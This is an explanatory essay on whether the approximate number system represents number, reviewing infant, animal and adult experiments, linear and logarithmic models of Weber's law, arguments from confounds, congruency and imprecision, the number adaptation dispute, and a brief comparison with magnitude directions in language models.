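# Whether analog magnitude systems represent number, in animals, infants and neural networks

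## What is the approximate number system, and what is disputed?

The approximate number system is the unlearned ability of humans and many other animals to estimate how many items a collection has, and to tell which of two collections has more, without counting. Psychologists also call it the number sense. It works for things seen or heard, takes a fraction of a second, and makes more errors when two numbers are closer in ratio. For example, someone who glances at two flocks of birds can tell at once that a flock of forty is larger than a flock of twenty, but hesitates between forty and thirty-seven.

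Psychologists and philosophers dispute what the approximate number system represents. The usual view is that it represents numbers approximately. Some critics think it detects area, density and other quantities that tend to correlate with number. Others think it represents a quantity that resembles number but is not number. The same question has since come up for language models, which arrange numbers along internal directions with roughly logarithmic spacing, similar to that in one standard model of the human system.

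### Eight dots and sixteen dots

*Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (Xu and Spelke, 2000) reports the best-known evidence from infants. The study relied on babies' tendency to look less and less at repeated displays and longer when something changes. Sixteen six-month-olds saw a series of cards printed with black dots. Half always saw 8 dots and half always saw 16, while the sizes and positions of the dots varied from card to card. Once an infant's looking time had dropped by half, or after 14 cards, the infant saw six test cards that alternated between 8 and 16 dots. The infants looked longer at the new number, for an average of 6.2 seconds against 4.7 for the familiar one, and 12 of the 16 showed this pattern. When Xu and Spelke repeated the procedure with 8 and 12 dots and another sixteen infants, looking times hardly differed.

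A card with 16 dots usually has more ink on it than a card with 8, so Xu and Spelke had to stop infants from using ink as a cue. They split the controls between the two phases. In the first phase, the 8-dot cards had larger dots, so that total dot area, brightness and contour length were equal on average for the two groups, though the 16-dot cards were twice as dense. On the test cards, density and dot size were equal, and total area and contour length doubled with the number. Infants who tracked only total area would have seen the same average area before the test in either group, so the two groups could not have preferred opposite cards. Researchers have long disputed whether controls of this sort are enough, and have tried to settle the question with later experiments using sounds and dots joined by lines.

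These experiments were small. The result for 8 and 16 only just reached statistical significance, and failing to find a difference in sixteen infants is weak evidence that infants cannot notice one. But later work found the same pattern. Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004), in *Core systems of number*, reviewed studies in which six-month-olds also told 16 dots from 32 but not 16 from 24. Infants showed the same limit with sequences of sounds. Precision improves with age. Hyde and Spelke (2010) put the ratio people can discriminate at 1:2 at six months, 2:3 at nine months, 3:4 in preschool children and 7:8 in adults.

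Animals perform in much the same way. Feigenson and colleagues describe rats that had learned to press a lever a set number of times. The number of presses scattered around the target, and the scatter grew in proportion to the target. Other rats learned to respond to the number of noise bursts in a sequence. When later sequences mixed the bursts with mild shocks to the skin, the rats responded to the total of both without further training. Rhesus monkeys that had learned to touch arrays of one to four items in ascending order then ordered new pairs of arrays with five to nine items, and their speed and accuracy varied with the ratio between the two numbers.

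### Weber's law and two ways to model it

All these results follow Weber's law, by which the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their absolute difference. Clarke and Beck give two examples in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*. It is easier to tell 8 from 10 than 10 from 12, although both pairs differ by two, and 10 is as easy to tell from 5 as from 20. Judgments of distance, duration and weight also follow the law, so following it is not enough to identify a system as one for number.

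Two models account for the law. In both, each look at a collection produces an internal value that varies from one look to the next. In the linear model, the values for n items follow a bell curve centered on n with a standard deviation of w times n, where w is the observer's Weber fraction. A smaller w means finer discrimination. For an observer with w = 0.15, ten dots produce a value between 8.5 and 11.5 on about two looks in three, and a hundred dots produce one between 85 and 115. In the logarithmic model, the bell curves all have the same width but are centered on the logarithms of the numbers, so neighboring large numbers are closer together than neighboring small ones.

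Accuracy under the linear model takes only a few steps to derive, and Lindskog, Winman and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring acuity of the approximate number system reliably and validly*, set them out. The observer sees n₁ and n₂ items, gets one noisy value for each, and picks the collection with the larger value. The difference between two independent bell-curve values follows a bell curve too. Its mean is the difference between the numbers, and its standard deviation is w√(n₁² + n₂²), because independent variances add. The observer answers correctly whenever this difference comes out with the right sign, and the probability of that is

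Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Multiply both numbers by the same factor and the factor cancels, which is Weber's law.

In the logarithmic model, the same reasoning gives Φ( ln(n_L/n_S) / (w√2) ), where n_L is the larger number and n_S is the smaller. Here are the two formulas side by side for w = 0.15.

| Pair | Correct, linear model | Correct, logarithmic model |
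|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 and 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 8 and 10 | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| 10 and 12 | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| 20 and 23 | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| 22 and 23 | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The pair 20 and 23 shows why w is called a just noticeable difference. The numbers differ by 15 percent, and the observer judges them correctly about three times in four, which is a common convention for "can just tell apart". The last row shows that accuracy falls gradually towards chance as the ratio nears one, so a "limit" such as 7:8 is only one point in that decline.

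The table also shows why it is hard to tell the models apart from behaviour. Errors depend on how much neighbouring bell curves overlap, and overlap grows in the same way whether the curves get wider or move closer together. The two formulas give almost the same results for ratios near one. They differ more for large ratios, but there nearly every answer is correct under either formula. An experimenter would need an enormous number of trials to detect a gap of a fifth of a percentage point.

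Response times give more evidence about whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Park and Starns (2015), in *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined*, analysed data from 110 adults who each compared pairs of dot arrays 768 times. Their median Weber fraction was 0.16, so the value in the table is realistic. Park and Starns fitted a diffusion model, in which an observer accumulates noisy evidence and responds when it reaches a threshold. If larger collections only add noise, as in the linear model, and the average evidence still depends on the absolute difference, the evidence should reach a threshold sooner, often the wrong one. People should then answer faster as they become less accurate. Instead, from 12 against 9 dots to 21 against 18, accuracy fell from 85 to 76 percent and responses slowed from 526 to 538 milliseconds. From 14 against 12 to 20 against 18, responses slowed from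 541 to 546 milliseconds. Park and Starns conclude that only the logarithmic model fits both accuracy and speed. However, the slowing is slight, and the conclusion depends on one particular way of building the linear model into a diffusion process.

Newer work casts doubt on the models' shared assumption that the number presented and the observer's w together determine the amount of noise. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) asked 36 people to estimate the number of dots in arrays shown for half a second. The arrays held 50 to 70 dots in one condition, 40 to 80 in another and 30 to 90 in a third. Estimates of 60 dots had a standard deviation of 4.2 in the narrow range, 6.8 in the middle one and 8.4 in the wide one. The linear model requires the scatter to grow steadily with the number, but it peaked near the middle of each range and shrank a little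 towards the ends. Some of that shrinkage is unsurprising, since a person who has learned that the answers stop at 70 has little room to overestimate 69. The doubling at 60 is harder to explain. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford take it to mean that the brain represents number only as precisely as the task makes worthwhile. If so, Weber's law describes how the system performs under many conditions, and a person's w depends partly on the test. The measured w also depends on how much care people take. In Park and Starns's data, people who set a higher threshold for responding had smaller Weber fractions, although that threshold has nothing to do with how well they perceive number.

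### A different system for the smallest sets

Weber's law fails for very small collections, and most researchers attribute this to a separate system. Feigenson and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of 10 and 12 months watched someone hide crackers one by one in two buckets, and then chose a bucket. They picked the larger amount with 1 against 2 and 2 against 3, but chose at random with 3 against 4, 2 against 4, 3 against 6 and even 1 against 4. By Weber's law, 1 against 4 should be much easier than 2 against 3, so the ratio cannot explain their failure. They failed whenever either bucket held more than three crackers. Rhesus monkeys choosing between hidden apple slices have a limit of four, succeeding with 3 against 4 but failing with 3 against 8.

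The proposed explanation is that infants and monkeys keep a separate mental record of each object, and can keep only three or four records at a time. They would not need to represent how many objects there are. The records also carry information about size, since infants preferred one large cracker to two small ones with half its total area. When dot displays control for area and contour, infants fail to tell 1 from 2 or 2 from 4, even though they can tell 8 from 16, which differ by the same ratio.

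Adults report the number of dots quickly and almost without error up to four, and slow down sharply after that. Feigenson and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the object-tracking system or from the approximate system, which may have too little noise at such small numbers to cause mistakes. The second explanation requires the approximate system to be very precise. Under the linear model with w = 0.15, an observer who rounded each internal value to the nearest whole number would report four dots correctly only about 60 percent of the time. In any case, an experiment that uses only one, two or three items is poor evidence about the approximate number system, because the infant or animal may have solved it by keeping track of individuals.

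### What a representation is about, and how

Everyone in the dispute can accept Weber's law, because the law describes performance and the dispute concerns content, which is what a representation is about. The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that carries its content. In a mercury thermometer, the vehicle is the height of the column and the content is the temperature. This representation is analog, meaning that its vehicle grows or shrinks with the quantity it represents.

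Clarke and Beck infer from Weber's law that the approximate number system is analog as well. The inference is reasonable, because an analog system represents nearby quantities with similar vehicles, so noise will make them hard to tell apart. It is less certain what the vehicle is in the brain. Clarke and Beck point to neurons in the intraparietal sulcus of monkeys, a fold in the parietal lobe, that respond most to a particular number. A neuron tuned to seven often fires for six or eight, and occasionally for five or nine. Such neurons are imprecise in the expected way, but the firing of a single neuron does not rise steadily with number as mercury rises with temperature, since it falls again once the number passes seven. If any vehicle does rise steadily with number, it has to be a property of many neurons together.

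Two representations can have the same content but differ in their mode of presentation, which is how they represent that content. An analog watch and a digital watch both represent the time, but a glance at the analog watch's hands gives "about ten to four", while the digital watch's numerals give 3:51. Clarke and Beck hold that the approximate number system and a schoolchild's concept of seven both represent number, and differ in the way the two watches do. Their opponents think this comparison assumes what is at issue, since we already know that both watches tell the time.

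Psychologists mostly write that the approximate number system detects "numerosity", but they rarely say whether numerosity is the same thing as number. The philosopher Tyler Burge has called the word "a hedge term" and proposed a more definite alternative.

Burge's proposal is one of six answers to the question of what the system represents. The psychologists Tali Leibovich and Titia Gebuis doubt that experiments have shown any response to number beyond responses to the quantities that accompany it. The others disagree largely about what a representation must be like to count as representing numbers, or numbers of a certain kind. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez require a precision that the system lacks. Burge, and after him the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, propose that the system represents something more general than number. The psychologists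 Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman argue that it represents numbers beyond those people use to count. The table gives each view as Clarke and Beck report it, with their own in the last row.

| What the system represents | Who holds this | The view in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous magnitudes | Leibovich; Gebuis | Judgments of "how many" come from area, density and similar cues |
| Something short of natural number | Carey | The system is too coarse to represent 1, 2, 3 and so on |
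| "Quantical" quantity | Núñez | An inexact sense of quantity that is not yet numerical |
| Pure magnitudes | Burge; Buijsman | Quantities that stand in ratios but are neither specifically discrete nor specifically continuous |
| Real numbers | Gallistel and Gelman | All points on the number line, including irrational ones such as √2 |
| Natural and rational numbers | Clarke and Beck | Whole numbers such as 7 and ratios such as 3.5, under an imprecise mode of presentation |

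### The same question about language models

Researchers can directly inspect the vehicle of representation in a language model. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one; a numeral such as "47" may be one token or two, depending on the model. At every layer, it computes a vector of activations for each token, called the hidden state. A magnitude direction is a line through the space of these vectors along which position varies with the size of a number or quantity. Researchers can look for one by fitting a linear probe, a linear function that reads some value out of the hidden states. A probe that works shows that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers must change the hidden state, for instance by moving it along the direction, and check whether the output changes. Where the spacing along such a direction is roughly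 logarithmic, 10 lies about as far from 20 as 100 does from 200, as in the logarithmic model of the human system. People also show a ratio effect with written numerals, and are quicker to say that 9 is larger than 5 than to say that 6 is larger than 5. But spacing is a property of the vehicle, and the content could be number, magnitude of no particular kind, or some feature of the numerals themselves, such as digit count or frequency in text. The likeness is also incomplete, because the model of the human system combines logarithmic spacing with noise, while a language model computes essentially the same hidden state each time it is given the same text.

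## Does the system respond to number, or to area and density?

Xu and Spelke divided their controls between two phases because displays that differ in number must also differ in something else. If eight equal dots cover 80 square millimetres in total, each covers 10. If sixteen dots cover the same total area, the mean dot area falls to 5, and an infant who looks longer at the new display may have noticed the smaller dots. If the experimenter fixes some other quantity instead, a different one changes with number. The table shows what changes when eight equal dots become sixteen.

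| Held fixed | Area of each dot | Total area | Total length of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each dot | unchanged | doubles | doubles |
| Total area | halves | unchanged | rises by 41% |
| Total length of outlines | falls to a quarter | halves | unchanged |

Number is also confounded with spacing. Going from eight dots to sixteen doubles the density if the dots fill the same region, or doubles the region's area if the density stays the same. Psychologists often measure that region by its convex hull, the smallest outline without dents that encloses all the dots.

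### The argument from confounds

Leibovich, Katzin and colleagues (2016), in *From "sense of number" to "sense of magnitude"*, argue that the difficulty of separating number from quantities such as area and density undermines the evidence for a number sense in infants, adults and animals. Some experimenters hold one quantity constant, such as total area, but then the array with more dots has smaller dots on average, so participants can answer from dot size. Others change the control from trial to trial. Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson (2008) asked 14-year-olds whether an array had more blue dots or more yellow ones. They matched the two colours for average dot size on half the trials and for total area on the other half. A participant could still use total area when the sizes matched and dot size when the areas matched. Sequences of flashes or tones have a similar problem, because more of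 them in two seconds also means a faster tempo.

Clarke and Beck call this the argument from confounds. They reply that scientists can rarely observe a property in isolation, and that scientists choose between hypotheses by looking at many experiments together. A sceptic therefore needs one principled rule that predicts people's answers across experiments, because explaining one trial by total area and the next by dot size is ad hoc.

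This reply works better against the argument as a whole than against its application to a single experiment. People could judge the blue and yellow dots by a fairly simple rule: choose the colour with more total area or, if the areas are equal, the one with smaller dots. But this rule fails when the more numerous colour has less total area, so people who still answer correctly must be doing something else. Pelland (2022), in *The Discrete, the Continuous, and the Approximate Number System*, adds that something in the brain would have to work out which cue goes with number on each trial, and that would be the job psychologists proposed the approximate number system to do. He also asks why only the perception of number should be in doubt. Average size and convex hull vary with other quantities too, and a sceptic could use the same reasoning to deny that anyone perceives them.

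Cantrell and Smith (2013) propose a more principled alternative, which Leibovich and colleagues endorse. In the first phase of an experiment like Xu and Spelke's, the dots keep changing in size and position, so their number is the steadiest feature of the display. Infants may learn during the session to attend to whatever varies least. This is a good reason to doubt that infants pay much attention to number in everyday life, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can represent it, since they must detect number, or something that stands in for it, to notice that it stays steady.

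### The argument from congruency

A different argument is that visual size biases people's judgments of number. Adults who have to pick the larger of two numerals are quicker when it is also printed in bigger type, and slower and less accurate when it is printed in smaller type. In Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), people who typed in the number of dots flashed on a screen gave higher estimates when the dots had a larger convex hull. Tokita and Ishiguchi (2010) found that adults underestimated the number of large dots and overestimated the number of small ones.

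Size and spacing affect how adults compare number even when they are poor cues to it. Leibovich and Henik (2014) had adults compare arrays of 5 to 25 dots in which these continuous magnitudes hardly correlated with number. The ratios between those magnitudes still accounted for about half of the variance in accuracy and speed that the analysis explained.

Gebuis, Cohen Kadosh and Gevers (2016) ask what use a dedicated number system would be if irrelevant sizes could distort its output. In their example, which Clarke and Beck quote, a traveller is choosing a queue at passport control, and it would be odd for the brain to extract the exact number of people in each queue and then distort the answer by taking the queue's length into account. Clarke and Beck call this the argument from congruency, after the term psychologists use for trials on which number and size agree.

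One argument holds that people do not represent number because area biases their judgments of it. A reply is that the same reasoning would rule out representations of other magnitudes. Judgments of duration shift with the size, brightness and length of what people see, and with distance, yet nobody concludes that people cannot perceive duration. The number of dots also biases judgments of their area and density, so by that logic people would not represent area either.

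Experiments support the second point only partly. Nys and Content (2012), as described by Leibovich and colleagues, found that number interfered with judgments of area more than area interfered with judgments of number. Hurewitz, Gelman and Schnitzer (2006) found that number interfered with judgments of area only when the two numbers were far apart. In a brain-imaging study with two to four dots, number affected area judgments only in people who had done the number task first. However, Clarke and Beck's argument does not require the two influences to be equal, because the example of duration shows that a quantity can bias a judgment without being the quantity judged.

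A noisy system that uses correlated information should also show such biases. Suppose a person's estimate of number has a relative error of 0.15, and total area supports a separate estimate with an error of 0.30. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Number then gets 80 percent of the weight and area 20 percent, and the error drops to about 0.13. If an experimenter shrinks the dots until the estimate from area is 20 percent too low, the combined estimate falls by 4 percent. The weighting that causes this small error in the laboratory improves estimates almost everywhere else.

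Smets and colleagues (2015) found the pattern this account predicts. Their participants' Weber fractions were best when every continuous magnitude went along with number, worse when the experimenters controlled one magnitude at a time, and worst when they controlled four at once. But Leibovich and colleagues can explain this result too, because they think people process number and continuous magnitudes together and use whatever is available. *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, Clarke and Beck's reply to 26 commentaries, therefore separates the radical conclusion that people do not represent number at all from the modest one that they represent it but compute it from continuous magnitudes. Some of the researchers behind the congruency experiments said in their commentary that they had meant only the modest conclusion.

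### How the brain might compute number

Models of how the brain estimates number are either direct or indirect. In a direct model, the brain picks out the individual items and adds them up. Dehaene and Changeux (1993) proposed one in which each item, whatever its size, leaves a mark on a map of locations, and a later stage sums the marks. In an indirect model, the brain estimates number from other properties of the image, without picking out the items. Dakin and colleagues (2011) suggested that it compares fine and coarse detail and derives number from information about area and density, since the number of dots equals their density multiplied by the area they cover.

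Clarke and Beck argue by analogy with depth that the system could represent number even if an indirect model is right. Many sceptics assume that it would then represent only area and density. People judge distance from several cues, including the difference between the two eyes' images, the faster apparent motion of near objects when the head moves, and the focusing of the lens. They may rely mainly on one cue on one occasion and another on the next. Psychologists still say that vision represents depth, because depth explains why people respond to these cues and predicts their judgments when the mixture changes.

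The analogy shows that a system can represent number even if it computes it indirectly, from cues such as area and density. Whether the approximate number system does so depends on how well its output tracks number when those cues change. If it multiplied density by area correctly for every display, its output would always match the number of items, and it would be pointless to insist that it "only" combined density and area. The case for number would be much weaker if the system were right only when larger collections also covered more space. The experiments that matter most are therefore those that vary number independently of the usual cues.

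### Is number easier to judge than area?

DeWind, Adams and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the effects of number, dot size and spacing on people's judgments. Total area is the number of dots times their mean area, so someone who relied on it would respond equally to a given proportional change in number or in dot size. Someone who relied on density would respond equally to proportional changes in number and spacing, but in opposite directions. Clarke and Beck report that people responded more to number than to size or spacing, which neither total area alone nor density alone would produce.

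Leibovich and colleagues object that number and area may have been correlated in these displays, perhaps strongly enough that people could do well by choosing the larger area. This is less of a problem here than in an experiment that only counted correct answers, because reliance on area should have produced equal responses to number and size. They also object that a related experiment used only five numbers but a wide spread of sizes and spacings, which may have made number stand out, and the method alone cannot rule this out.

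Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2016) asked people to judge the area, density and number of dots, and found them most sensitive to number. This is hard to explain with a simple indirect model, in which people multiply noisy estimates of area and density, because the noise in both would carry over into the result. Independent errors of 15% in area and density would give an error of about 21% in number, so number should have been the hardest of the three to judge. A defender of the model could say that the errors partly cancel, or that the brain's early measurements are more precise than the judgments people can report.

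Infants show a similar advantage for number. Six-month-olds notice a 1:2 change in number, but they need a 1:4 change in total area or a 1:3 change in total perimeter. When Libertus, Starr and Brannon (2014) set a change in number against a change in total area, infants preferred to look at the change in number. Leibovich and colleagues suspect that the infants were responding to the size of the individual dots. A commentary printed next to *Right idea, wrong magnitude system*, by Lourenco, Aulet and colleagues, replies that dot size changed at least as much on the side where total area changed. In one comparison, number changed by a ratio of 1:3 on one side and total area by 1:5 on the other, and the size of individual dots changed by the same ratio as the number or area on each side. The infants still looked longer at the side where number changed.

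All these comparisons depend on measuring area correctly, and there is evidence that psychologists have not. Barth and Shusterman, in *Numerical cognition needs more and better distinctions, not fewer*, cite three experiments by Barth (2008) in which judgments of total area followed perceived area rather than physical area. Some apparent congruency effects disappeared when she used perceived area in the analysis. Yousif and Keil (2020) found that people were more sensitive to "additive area" than to number. Additive area is an item's height plus its width, rather than its height times its width.

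For round dots, additive area is proportional to diameter, as is the length of the outline. The table above shows that doubling the number of dots while keeping their total physical area fixed increases the summed outlines by 41 percent, so the summed diameters also grow by 41 percent. When an experiment equates physical area, the more numerous display therefore still has a substantially larger perceived area. Some of the sensitivity that psychologists have attributed to number may be sensitivity to this difference in perceived area.

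Joonkoo Park objects that controlling for perceived area puts number in severe conflict with the other magnitudes, which suppresses sensitivity to number. Yousif and Keil do not think perceived area explains everything, and write that "the human visual system is certainly able to extract number." Barth and Shusterman agree that the system represents number. Aulet and Lourenco add that people perceive number and area as integral dimensions, meaning that they cannot attend to one without being affected by the other. Clarke and Beck reply that loudness and pitch are also integral, yet people hear both. So it is now doubtful that number is the most salient property of a dot array, but there is other support for the claim that people represent number.

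### Comparing dots with tones

Comparing an array of dots with a sequence of tones requires a quantity that both share, which can't be area or convex hull because tones have neither. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played newborns sequences of a fixed number of sounds, then showed them arrays with the same or a different number of items. The newborns' looking time depended on whether the numbers matched, and the effect varied with the ratio between the numbers.

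Leibovich and colleagues accept that evidence of this kind is strong in principle but advise caution. In a review of studies with infants aged five to eight months, only two of the six studies found that infants preferred the matching display. Newborns also see poorly and may not be able to tell neighbouring items apart. Lourenco and colleagues tested this concern by calculating how fine the detail was in 50 of the displays when viewed from 60 centimetres. It averaged 0.5 light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and 1.4 in the most crowded parts, both below the newborn limit of about 1.8 or 2.

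This calculation does not rule out that a newborn who hears more simply prefers to look at more, or expects a fuller picture after a busier sequence, without representing how many sounds or items there were. An experiment with older children is therefore better evidence. Barth, La Mont and colleagues (2005) asked preschoolers, who were too young to count reliably, which of two collections had more. The children did roughly as well comparing dots with tones as comparing dots with dots, and their accuracy depended on the ratio. Matching "a lot to hear" with "a lot to see" would not explain this performance. To decide whether twenty dots outnumber thirty tones, a child needs a common scale for both, and dot area cannot be that scale because no particular amount of it equals one tone.

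Gebuis and colleagues reply that if people represented number independently of the senses, they should compare numbers across senses as well as they do within one, but in some experiments they do worse. Clarke and Beck think this is unsurprising, because two visual arrays usually offer extra cues that agree with number, and people lose those cues when they compare dots with tones. The cue-combination account therefore predicts the result that the sceptics cite.

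Fish provide related evidence from vision alone. In another commentary on Leibovich and colleagues, Agrillo and Bisazza describe an experiment in which one-day-old fish chose the larger of two groups. The apparatus let the fish see only one companion at a time, so they could not judge the area or density of either group from any single view. Agrillo and Bisazza caution that some of the fish results have other explanations, and fish that can see whole groups do use total area.

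### Joining dots with lines

The best evidence that the system responds to number, rather than to area and density, comes from experiments that connected items with lines. He, Zhang and colleagues (2009) and Franconeri, Bemis and Alvarez (2009) added thin lines to arrays of dots, circles or squares and asked people to compare the numbers of items while ignoring the lines. When the lines joined items in pairs, people judged that there were fewer items. Franconeri and colleagues then put small gaps in the lines, which barely changed the display's area or its fine and coarse detail but greatly weakened the effect.

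When lines connect items, there are fewer separate objects, and people judge the number to be lower. A person who judged number from the amount of ink should have judged it to be higher, since lines add ink. Density and convex hull do not explain the result either, because the items stay where they are. Clarke and Beck say they have found no sceptics who discuss these experiments.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman suggested in a commentary that people may have solved the task with the object-tracking system, which handles three or four items. He had in mind a figure with four circles, which Clarke and Beck point out was only an illustration. The displays in the experiment had 12, 24 or 48 circles, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent connected. Fornaciai and Park (2018) found the same underestimation with 16 and 32 dots. Kirjakovski and Matsumoto (2016) produced it without drawing connections,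 using notched discs arranged so that people see illusory edges between them.

When lines connect the dots in pairs, people's judgments fall between the number of dots and the number of pairs, so the individual dots still have some influence. Even so, it is hard to see which combination of area, density and outline would respond so strongly to a small gap. The effect also suggests that the system depends on what counts as one item, which bears on Burge's proposal that it represents pure magnitudes.

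### Do people adapt to number?

Looking at something for a while can change how the next thing looks, an effect psychologists call adaptation. After staring at a waterfall, for example, people see the rocks beside it drift upward. Many psychologists treat adaptation to a property as a sign that the property is perceived and not just judged. Burr and Ross (2008) reported that people adapt to number. In their demonstration, the viewer stares for 30 seconds at a point with about 200 dots on its left and about 10 on its right. When about 30 dots then appear on each side, the right side looks clearly fuller. In one of their experiments, adapting to 400 dots made 100 dots look like about 30.

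Clarke and Beck originally cited adaptation as evidence that people respond to number. They gave particular weight to Arrighi, Togoli and Burr (2014), who found that a rapid series of tones lowered the apparent number of things seen afterwards. They also used adaptation against critics who deny that number can be perceived. Earlier critics had said that people adapt to density rather than number, and Clarke and Beck replied by citing newer experiments that controlled for density.

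Clarke has since co-written the most thorough critique of number adaptation. *Number adaptation: A critical look* (Yousif, Clarke and Brannon, 2024) proposes that vision filters out "old news". When 30 dots replace 200 on the left, many of the new dots appear at or near places where a dot was before. The visual system treats these as the same dots and suppresses them, so the viewer sees fewer. On this hypothesis, nobody adapts to number. Filtering can only remove dots, so the hypothesis also implies that a sparse display never makes a later one look fuller.

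Yousif and colleagues tested whether people adapt to number in eight preregistered experiments, with twenty observers in each of the tests described here. In one, observers saw a sparse display on one side and a medium one on the other, followed by two medium displays. They judged the formerly sparse side to have more dots 78 percent of the time, as Burr and Ross would expect. When only one display was shown beforehand, observers chose the side opposite the medium display 73 percent of the time, but chose the side of the sparse display only 54 percent of the time, no better than chance. So the effect seemed to come from the medium display, which should have had no effect if people adapt to number. Other experiments found no adaptation to moving dots, though Yousif and colleagues urge caution about that result, and no reliable adaptation between tones and flashes.

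Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024) argue in *Number adaptation: reply* that the effects of filtering are real but tiny. Yousif and colleagues had found that when all the new dots on one side overlapped with old ones and none on the other side did, observers chose the side without overlap 59 percent of the time. Burr and colleagues calculate that this is a third of a just noticeable difference. In their own experiment, people looked at 100 dots for five seconds and then judged 50. The apparent number fell by about 35 percent, whether the new dots overlapped with the old ones completely, partly or not at all. When people looked at 6 dots and then judged 12, the apparent number rose by 16 percent.

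The two groups also disagree about whether adaptation survives a change in the dots' colour. Yousif and colleagues take earlier work to show that it vanishes, which would be strange for an effect that supposedly carries over from sounds to sights. Burr and colleagues say that it only shrinks, from 27 to 10 percent. They also cite an experiment on confidence as evidence that adaptation changes perception. People are normally least confident and slowest when two displays look equal to them. Adaptation moved this point along with the apparent number, but changing the rewards shifted people's answers without moving it.

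Burr and colleagues have the stronger argument on overlap, because an effect that remains at full strength without any overlap cannot come mainly from individual dots at repeated locations. Yousif and colleagues could widen the hypothesis to include dots that the brain wrongly takes to have moved, but that would make it harder to test. With sparse displays, one group finds an increase of 16 percent and the other finds none. Burr and colleagues suggest that the dots in the other laboratory were too dense, but this has not been tested. The dispute over tones is also unresolved. Burr and colleagues count eight studies in which sequences of sensations or actions changed apparent number, while Yousif and colleagues could not reproduce the effect and propose a joint replication in several laboratories.

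Durgin's reply, *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025), falls between the two positions. He finds the criticisms well motivated, and his new experiment confirms that a medium display has the effect Yousif and colleagues predicted. But he doubts their explanation in terms of specific dots, because adaptation accumulates. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon answer both replies in *Seven reasons to (still) doubt the existence of number adaptation*.

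Clarke and Beck's case is weaker without adaptation, but less so than one might expect. Adaptation between tones and dots is no longer settled evidence against the argument from confounds. The same is true of an experiment by Fornaciai, Cicchini and Burr (2016), in which lines between dots appeared to change how much people adapted, because Yousif and colleagues found a different pattern when they ran a version of it. But the preschoolers' comparisons of dots with tones and the original dumbbell effect do not depend on adaptation.

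Yousif and colleagues still consider it plausible that people perceive number and do not merely infer it, although this claim has lost one of its main supports. They note that people seem to perceive some properties, such as symmetry, without adapting to them. They also point to illusions of number that persist even when people know the correct answer. For example, dots of a single colour look more numerous than the same number of dots in mixed colours.

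## Does the system's imprecision rule out numbers?

The experiments with joined dots, and those comparing dots with tones, suggest that people respond to how many things there are and not only to area or density. A critic can accept this and still argue that the approximate number system is too imprecise to represent number. Clarke and Beck call this the argument from imprecision and think it may be the most prominent objection to their view.

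The general argument is that the system does not represent numbers, because numbers are exact and the system is imprecise. The number 23 is exactly one more than 22, but a person who glances at 23 dots does not reliably form a representation of exactly 23. If they did, they would have no trouble telling 23 dots from 22.

This conclusion does not follow from the premises. Every person has an exact weight, but a witness who says a man was "as heavy as a linebacker" has still described his weight. Someone with six coins can say they have "exactly six" or "about six", and both statements are about the number of coins. The critic needs another premise that connects what a representation is about with what its user can detect.

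### The missing premise

Clarke and Beck suggest that critics tacitly rely on a "sensitivity principle", which says that representing a thing requires sensitivity to its essential properties, the ones it could not lack. They distinguish two versions:

- **Strong:** if X has certain properties essentially, then representing X requires being sensitive to all of them.
- **Weak:** if X has certain properties essentially, then representing X requires being sensitive to some of them.

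The strong version would make the argument valid. If 23 is essentially one more than 22, a system insensitive to such exact differences could not represent 23. But the strong version has clear counterexamples. Water is essentially H₂O, yet people wanted glasses of water long before anyone knew chemistry, and people who cannot tell gold from fool's gold can still want a gold watch.

A critic might reply that such people rely on experts, which rats cannot do. The buyer means by "gold" whatever a chemist would call gold. Clarke and Beck's example of distance avoids this reply, because it concerns perception. Distances are dense, meaning that between any two there is a third. Vision is not sensitive to this density, because its resolution is limited. When the Christmas lights on a string come on one after another, people see movement, because the brain's motion detectors cannot distinguish a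 series of small jumps from continuous motion. The strong principle would therefore imply that nobody can see distances.

The weak version is more plausible, since something has to make a representation about water and not about some other liquid. But it does not help the critic, who would still have to explain why a system must be sensitive to exactness. Clarke and Beck argue that the approximate number system is sensitive to a different essential property of number. Number is a second-order property, which means a collection has a number only relative to a sortal, a criterion for what counts as one item. Twelve shoes are also six pairs, but they weigh the same however we count them. When lines join dots into pairs, people's estimates fall, so the system's output depends on what counts as one item.

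Satisfying the weak principle is not enough to show that a system represents number. Areas can be ordered from smaller to larger, as numbers can, so a system that detected only order would pass the same test. A critic can therefore reasonably ask for more, but has to say what and why. According to Clarke and Beck, none of the 26 commentaries on their article tried to defend the sensitivity principle.

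### Carey on natural numbers

Susan Carey gives the best-known version of the argument in her book *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). As Clarke and Beck quote her, the approximate number system is "not powerful enough to represent the natural numbers", which are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The successor function generates these numbers by adding one each time, so the successor of six is seven. For Carey, a representation of seven as a natural number has to apply to exactly seven things and capture that seven comes right after six.

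She gives two reasons for thinking that the approximate number system cannot do this. First, the system cannot detect small differences between large collections. She writes that "the difference between eight and nine is not experienced at all". Second, the system treats five and six as more alike than four and five, which obscures the successor function. Adding one is the same operation wherever we start, but on a logarithmic scale the gap between 4 and 5 is ln(5/4), or 0.22, while the gap between 5 and 6 is 0.18 and the gap between 22 and 23 is only 0.04. A child who had only this scale would have no reason to think that each step adds the same amount.

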